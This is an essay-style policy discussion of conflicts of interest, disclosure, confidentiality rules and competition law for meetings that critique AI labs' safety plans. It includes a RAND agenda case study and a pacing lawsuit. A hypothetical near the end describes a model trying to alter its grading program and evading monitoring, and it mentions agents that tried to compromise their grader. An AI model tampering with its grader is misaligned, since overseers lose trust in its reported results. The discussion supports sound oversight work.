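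Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure makes advice more biased. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. Disclosure can also ease an adviser's conscience, because the listener has been warned. The coin experiment had a weakness, since participants tended to underestimate the jars' value and inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. Cain therefore describes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. This time recipients significantly discounted the disclosed advice, which tended to help them, but disclosure had again made the advice more biased.

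Later experiments had results more favorable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020) review three of them in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when recipients learned how good earlier advice had been and advisers could gain or lose a reputation. Church and Kuang found that it helped when recipients could punish bad advice, and Sah found that it helped when advisers worked under a strong professional norm of putting clients first.

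Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. In Koch and Schmidt's version, advisers knew the true value within a narrow range, so feedback often exposed a false suggestion as a lie. Real experts with conflicts of interest usually believe what they say, and a listener can seldom prove that they don't. Cain had a position to defend, having helped run the experiments that made disclosure look harmful, but the objection is a good one. It applies strongly to alignment, where nobody knows the right answer and a biased judgement is hard to tell from an honest one.

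Disclosing a conflict of interest can put pressure on the person who hears it. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which people who had learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more obliged to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide away from the adviser. At a meeting, a participant who announces a tie to the lab and then defends its plan puts the same pressure on everyone else. Organisers should collect written declarations beforehand and let people vote privately.

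Unlike advice about a coin jar, a published critique lets readers follow the argument and check the evidence. Disclosure helps them see where to check most carefully. Disclosure is much less useful when a critic offers only an overall impression, such as that a lab's staff seem to take safety seriously.

### A worked case: RAND's security agenda

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for protecting AI systems against theft, sabotage and misuse, opens with an unusually frank disclosure. Researchers from RAND, a large American research institute, produced it with staff of Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI systems for labs and governments. Three authors work for Irregular, including two co-founders who own shares in it. According to the disclosure, Irregular's researchers helped to design the interviews and workshop behind the agenda, and the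 company could profit if people adopt the recommendations. Another author, Everett Smith, worked on the paper while at RAND and has since co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for supervising AI agents. Watertight could also benefit, but the disclosure doesn't mention it helping to design the workshop.

The researchers drew up a list of 60 possible projects from five interviews. They then invited 14 experts to a workshop under the Chatham House Rule: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The experts added ideas, the researchers merged duplicates, and each expert rated every project's importance from 1 to 5. Afterwards, seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts in each area. To calculate cost-effectiveness, they added one to the number of existing efforts, multiplied the result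 by average effort, and divided average importance by that product, so projects score well if they are important, easy and neglected.

Two of the three highest cost-effectiveness scores went to services that Irregular sells. Protocols for auditing AI companies scored 1.74, and specifications for top-level red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, scored 1.27. The red-teaming project would not have made the list on importance alone, because it scored 18 and the tenth most important project scored 35.2.

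We would expect this pattern if Irregular had steered the result, but also if its founders had noticed a neglected problem and started a company to work on it. The experts gave their ratings independently, and the project they rated most important, a national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies, has no obvious connection with Irregular's business. Although the tie is certain, the agenda contains no evidence of bias.

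The design still left a lot to the people who ran it, who wrote the first list, decided which ideas were duplicates and chose how to convert the ratings into scores. A rating of 4 counted as 10 points and a rating of 5 as 100, to reflect the wording of the scoring guide. In a group of 14, one expert who changes a rating from 4 to 5 therefore raises a project's average by more than six points. Fewer than 12 points separated the project rated most important from the tenth, so two experts giving the tenth project a 5 instead of a 4 could have moved it to first place. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the scale may amplify extreme ratings.

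RAND's main safeguard was peer review by people with no financial interest in the outcome. The reviewers received the full disclosure statement first, and RAND asked them specifically whether the method could favour the authors with conflicts and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This is a much better use of disclosure than a line at the end of a paper, because reviewers have time to investigate and can demand changes. But reviewers who see only the finished work can't easily tell which projects were left off the first list. It would have been safer to keep Irregular's staff out of the design and invite them to the workshop as experts. Someone without a stake could still repeat the count of existing efforts, recalculate the ranking with ordinary 1-to-5 ratings and check whether auditing and red-teaming keep their places.

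### Remedies that organisers can use

Independent funding addresses the most direct pressure on researchers. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. In an earlier fundraising post, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was then open to donations from lab employees, provided they made up less than half of its funding and none came from senior decision-makers. She admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and one remains: the labs still give it a significant amount of free use of their models. METR could reduce this problem by publishing what that use would have cost, so that readers could judge how much it depends on each company.

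Independence from companies may also leave a researcher dependent on one or two donors. This problem will grow if new money from AI fortunes reaches safety groups. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Anthropic's seven co-founders promised in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth, without naming recipients. A nonprofit that refuses such gifts may have to stay small. One that accepts them could ask for several years of funding up front, through a fund whose managers have no say in the nonprofit's research, so that a critical report doesn't put the next payment at risk.

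Rules on hospitality are easy to adopt, though the medical evidence doesn't support a precise limit. A cap of $50 per meal would have allowed nearly all the lunches that DeJong and colleagues studied. Changing who pays makes more sense. The organiser can cover everyone's food from a common budget and offer outsiders travel grants on fixed terms, while lab staff pay their own way. Participants can then still eat together, which is how many collaborations start, without owing a company for the meal.

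Recusal means that someone with a strong tie to a lab takes no part in a particular decision. For a critique of one lab's plan, it should cover people who own shares in the lab, have applied for a job there, work for it under contract or live with one of its employees. They could explain the plan and answer questions but wouldn't vote on the conclusions or write the summary. Extending the rule to everyone with a friend at the lab would leave too few experts. For friendships, it is enough that friends don't review each other's work and that whoever checks the summary against the evidence has no strong tie to the lab.

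The RAND case suggests that control of the agenda deserves as much attention as the vote. Lab staff may prefer to discuss a technical weakness they already know how to fix, and an outside evaluator may prefer one that calls for more evaluation. Both should be able to propose questions, but someone who gains nothing from the answers should make the final choice and publish the rejected questions, so that readers can see what the meeting left out. The organiser should also declare its interests, especially if it consults for labs or relies on them to send famous speakers.

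Dependence on access is the hardest problem for an organiser, because only the lab can grant access. Written terms, like those that METR and Apollo have negotiated, are the main protection. An organiser can help a little by inviting at least two evaluators who don't need anything from the lab, alongside those who do. If the two groups reach different conclusions from the same evidence, the difference is worth investigating.

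### The value of people with ties

Strict rules have a serious drawback, because people without ties often don't know enough to criticise well. Barnes wrote that the labs' arguments for the safety of their models increasingly depend on details of how they trained them. METR therefore needs staff who could otherwise work at a lab, and has to compete with the labs' salaries. Someone who has never trained a large model may criticise a step that the company abandoned a year ago, or miss the one that is likely to fail. A weak criticism can be worse than none, since the company can refute it in public and appear to have answered its critics.

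People with ties to AI companies have knowledge that makes them worth hearing, but a group can hear them without giving them control of its verdict. A former employee can explain how a training run works, and people who have never worked at the company can then decide what to conclude. Ties also differ in strength. Someone who left a lab two years ago and sold their shares has useful knowledge and less to lose than someone waiting for a job offer, though old loyalties and grudges can last.

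People outside the labs also have relevant knowledge. Staff of government institutes have tested models from several companies, and statisticians can often tell that an experiment doesn't support its conclusion without knowing how the model was trained. An organiser could ask these people to write their objections first, then ask lab staff and former employees to correct factual mistakes, and publish both versions. Readers would see which objections remained, and whether the corrections removed errors or only made the criticism more polite.

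## What may be said, shared and published

An organiser can publish objections and corrections side by side only if the participants agreed to this beforehand. Most meetings follow one of four rules, or a mixture of them.

| Rule | Candour | What outsiders can verify | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the record | Low for lab staff, who will mostly repeat what their company has already published | Who said what, and whether they later kept to it | Nobody once the words are out, though an employer can refuse to send anyone |
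| Publication after participants' review | Fairly high, because people can talk first and cut later | The approved text and the names on it, but not what people removed | Anyone with a veto, and often that person's employer |
| Chatham House Rule | Fairly high, if a remark doesn't give away its speaker | Very little, because nobody can ask the speaker to confirm a claim | Nobody can stop participants from using what they heard, but they may not name its source |
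| Full confidentiality | Highest, if participants trust each other | Nothing | Every participant |

Nobody seems to have tested how these rules affect lab staff, so the judgements about candour rest on experience and common sense.

Review after the meeting gives the most power to people who weren't there. One of Conjecture's discussions stayed private because OpenAI advised its employee against publishing it. An organiser can prevent this by limiting what reviewers may change. Participants could correct their own words, and a company could remove the kinds of trade secret listed in advance, but nobody could delete another person's criticism. If a company didn't reply within two weeks, the text would be published. The published version should mark where a company removed something.

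The Chatham House Rule protects speakers less in a small field. If only two of ten guests work for labs, anyone who later hears a remark about an unreleased model can guess who said it. The rule also makes distortions hard to correct, since a speaker who objects to a false account reveals who they are.

Different sessions can follow different rules, as long as the chair announces the rule before anyone speaks. A lab could present its plan on the record in the morning and discuss failed experiments under the Chatham House Rule in the afternoon.

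### What lab employees may say

Confidentiality agreements generally forbid lab staff to tell outsiders about unreleased models, training methods or internal test results, and no meeting rule, such as a promise not to quote speakers, changes that. Employees can lose their jobs even over authorised contact, if Tomek Korbak is right that OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR. An organiser should therefore ask the company beforehand for written permission that lists the subjects its employees may discuss.

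Companies also review papers before publication, and not only for trade secrets. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on papers about generative AI that it considered strategic. According to the newspaper's sources, the company had also stopped a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation against OpenAI. If approval of a written critique takes six months, the lab may already have abandoned the plan it describes, so a company that sends staff to a critique session should agree to a deadline for its review.

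Opinions seem to be easier to publish than evidence. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, several people who still worked at labs spoke publicly about the danger. The Irish Times quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10%, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, who feared that AI "will kill us all". Neither statement revealed anything about an unreleased model. An outsider may therefore find it much easier to learn how worried a lab employee is than to learn which test result caused the worry.

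A non-disparagement agreement goes further than a confidentiality contract because it can forbid criticism based entirely on public information. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he believed it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back earned shares.

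Within days OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause and released former employees from it, except where it also bound the company. That June, 13 current and former lab employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking AI companies not to enforce agreements that prevent criticism over risks. Anthropic admitted in July that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. In October 2024 it committed in its safety policy that no such clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. These changes make former employees more useful as critics, though their confidentiality contracts still apply.

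The law now protects some disclosures, but hardly any that someone would make at a workshop. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to punish certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act. It covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so many engineers aren't protected. Those staff are protected only if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over them or the power to investigate the problem. An employee who tells workshop guests instead can't rely on the act. Organisers should explain this to guests and state in any confidentiality agreement that it doesn't restrict reports to the authorities.

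### How safety talk spreads technical knowledge

Companies have a good reason for some of this secrecy, because explaining why a model fails often also shows how to improve it. Noam Brown's warning in Seoul about small computing budgets was useful safety advice, but a rival developer could infer that its own model might do much better with more time to think.

Such leaks can make institutions reluctant to send people. Guest and colleagues also fear that leaks will help the most advanced developers progress faster, leaving less time to prepare for dangerous systems. Knowledge may also reach more developers, which makes it more likely that one of them is reckless and means that more of them have to agree before any restraint works. Guest and colleagues concede that some reasons for wanting wider access to advanced AI are legitimate, such as the fear that a few companies will hold too much power.

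The advice to discuss only conceptual questions, and to choose participants who will leave out technical specifics, probably does little harm at a first meeting between Chinese and American scientists. But following it in a technical critique can mean leaving out the main evidence.

Suppose a lab says that its monitoring system catches most attempts by a model to sabotage its work. Critics can't calculate from "most" how likely it is that an attempt will get through. If the system catches 94% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts will get through is about 95% (1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). At a detection rate of 99.9%, the chance falls to about 5%. Critics need to know the detection rate and how hard the test was, and a competitor couldn't learn how to build a stronger model from either.

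A ban on sharing any specifics is too broad for this kind of meeting. Labs can usually share failure rates, test conditions and approximate computing budgets while keeping training recipes, data and model architecture confidential. Some objections depend on the training recipe, for example if critics suspect that the lab trained the model on material resembling the test. In those cases, two or three outside experts could read the details under a confidentiality agreement and tell the other participants whether the objection holds. The others would have to trust them, which is a drawback, but a smaller one than dropping the objection.

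Choosing participants for their discretion also has a drawback, because a company may regard anyone who has published embarrassing findings as indiscreet, even if that person has never leaked a secret. Organisers should exclude people only for breaking an agreement, and should not let the company decide who is excluded.

### What rivals may discuss

Competition law also limits what participants may share when staff from two or more labs attend. A meeting between one lab and its critics raises few such problems, because the critics don't sell a competing product.

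In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, which courts take to mean unreasonable restraints. A company that slows down on its own doesn't violate this section, because it hasn't made an agreement. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts usually judge agreements in one of two ways. They treat price fixing and similar arrangements as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

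Joint safety research will usually come under the rule of reason. Two labs that compare methods for detecting deception may both improve their products, and each still decides what to sell and when. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares this to a 2014 policy in which the US competition agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, which they distinguished from information about prices, costs, output and business plans. By analogy, labs should be fairly safe discussing a model's vulnerabilities, incident reports and defences. Release dates, training budgets and the pace of development are riskier subjects, though a critic of an alignment plan will often want to know when the lab intends to train its next model.

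An agreement to slow development is riskier because a court could see it as an agreement between competitors to produce less, which is normally illegal per se. A good motive may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering would endanger the public. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* advises that a court will view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. A federal law on joint research offers partial protection by guaranteeing that courts apply the rule of reason and by limiting damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output.

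A company's own decision can be hard to distinguish from an agreement. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead argues that OpenAI could stop competing on its own but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and that doing both might amount to an illegal agreement.

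This is awkward for private meetings meant to reassure labs about their rivals' intentions. "We would delay if you did" is close to an offer, and a lawyer for customers suing the labs could present the other lab's delay as acceptance.

Organisers can reduce the risk of breaking competition law with a written agenda that leaves out prices, release dates and future investment. A competition lawyer in the room can stop any conversation that turns to these subjects, and the minutes can record that it stopped. These precautions don't make an unlawful agreement lawful, and participants can still reach one outside the meeting. Independent researchers can collect sensitive figures from each lab and share only the combined results. If they attend, more people could also testify about what happened. But a researcher who tells one lab what another is willing to delay may help the two coordinate, and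 courts have held go-betweens liable for that in other industries.

Outsiders can safely argue in public that every lab should slow down, which rival labs can't easily do together. Each company can then respond separately. Lab staff and outsiders can also ask the government to impose limits on everyone, as *Pacing the Frontier* did when it asked for help with an international effort.

Keeping useful results inside the group can create a different legal problem. About 40 large companies share security information through Project Glasswing. In an article about the project, ProMarket warned that exchanging information can itself be illegal, and that companies left out of the group may be at a disadvantage. Organisers of a meeting on safety methods can address much of this objection by publishing the methods.

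### The lawsuit over pacing

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies in democratic countries set common safety standards and limit the pace of unchecked AI advances. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day.

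Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies in a federal court in California. According to Newsday's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They hope to represent other subscribers across the country. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that they don't object to a company slowing down on its own. But they cite the July staff statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier. A court may therefore one day read a joint text signed by employees, even if they only asked the government for help.

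The plaintiffs may have the most trouble proving that there was an agreement. Executives who praise an essay on the same day have not necessarily promised each other anything, and the proposal left most of the details open. But the executives' private conversations could matter a great deal if the case gets far enough that the companies have to hand over documents. A promise of confidentiality between participants would not normally keep notes of a meeting out of court.

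The case is still at an early stage, and as of early December there appears to be no ruling on whether the companies broke the law. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and move its part of the dispute to private arbitration. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let it separate.

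Amodei and Altman disagreed about whether the labs need legal protection before they talk. Amodei wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

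Officials were unenthusiastic. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson suspected that established companies wanted to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any lab with a concern. Then, on 29 September, the companies signed a White House accord, agreeing to meet regularly and set safety standards (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)). The accord is voluntary, and only a statute can create a new exemption from competition law.

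In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from a panel of competition experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that reduce competition. Another thought that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not say how many experts replied, so the answers are useful as arguments but are weak evidence of how common each view is among experts.

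Guidance would help, because the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and were still working on new ones in July 2026. In the meantime, labs can ask the Justice Department to review a specific proposal. Neither guidance nor a review would have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. Guidance describes what the agencies intend to do, and private plaintiffs can still sue, although a court may find the agencies' view persuasive.

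The lawsuit is less alarming for most workshops than it may appear. Labs can already compare tests and report failures to each other, so organisers shouldn't accept competition law as an excuse for refusing to discuss those subjects.

### One failure under four rules

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a lab finds that in six of 400 test runs, an unreleased model tried to alter the program grading its work. The company's monitoring caught only two of these attempts. Holland & Knight notes that the AI agents in the Hugging Face incident also tried to compromise the system grading them.

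An engineer at an AI company attends a 30-person meeting whose participants include a professor, an outside evaluator and an engineer from a rival lab. Her company lets her discuss failed tests but not training methods, which limits what the others can learn from her.

An AI company employee may know that her company's monitoring missed four attempts by a model to tamper with tests. If she meets a researcher on the record, her communications team will probably approve only something like "models sometimes tamper with tests". Regulators, journalists and rivals would then hear that statement without learning about the missed attempts. If the company did approve the figures, holding the meeting on the record would be the best rule for the public, because anyone could ask a year later whether the monitoring had improved.

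If publication is allowed after review, she can give the figures at the meeting. The professor points out that six attempts are too few for a good estimate, since the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. They agree that the lab should plant 200 attempts and count how many the monitoring catches. If the company has an unlimited veto, it can remove the whole exchange before publication. If it can remove only listed secrets, readers learn which company's monitoring failed, why the professor doubted the estimate and what test the lab should run.

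Under the Chatham House Rule, the rival engineer can tell her colleagues the next morning that they should check whether their own models can reach the grading program. The evaluator can add the same check to tests of every lab's models. Knowledge spreads fastest among experts this way. But the public hears at most that some lab had a problem, and every company can imply that the problem was at another company.

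Full confidentiality might encourage the first engineer to describe exactly how the model reached the program, so the people in the room would understand the flaw best. But the rival engineer couldn't tell her colleagues why she wanted to inspect their grading program, though she might quietly inspect it herself. The evaluator couldn't mention the finding in a report. If the model later broke into another company's systems, the public might never learn that 30 people had known about an early sign.

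Under any of the rules, the two engineers may discuss how to protect a grading program. If one suggests that both labs postpone their next models until they have fixed the program, the lawyer should interrupt, and each company should decide on its own whether to wait. An engineer who believes that her company is ignoring a catastrophic danger can also report it to California's attorney general, if the state's law covers her job.

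For a finding like this, the organiser could hold the discussion under the Chatham House Rule and afterwards ask the company to approve a named account that includes the failure rate and the test conditions. The account could leave out how the model reached the program until the company has fixed the problem. Security researchers who find a flaw in software often give the maker about 90 days before they publish, and a similar deadline here would prevent the missing details from being withheld indefinitely.
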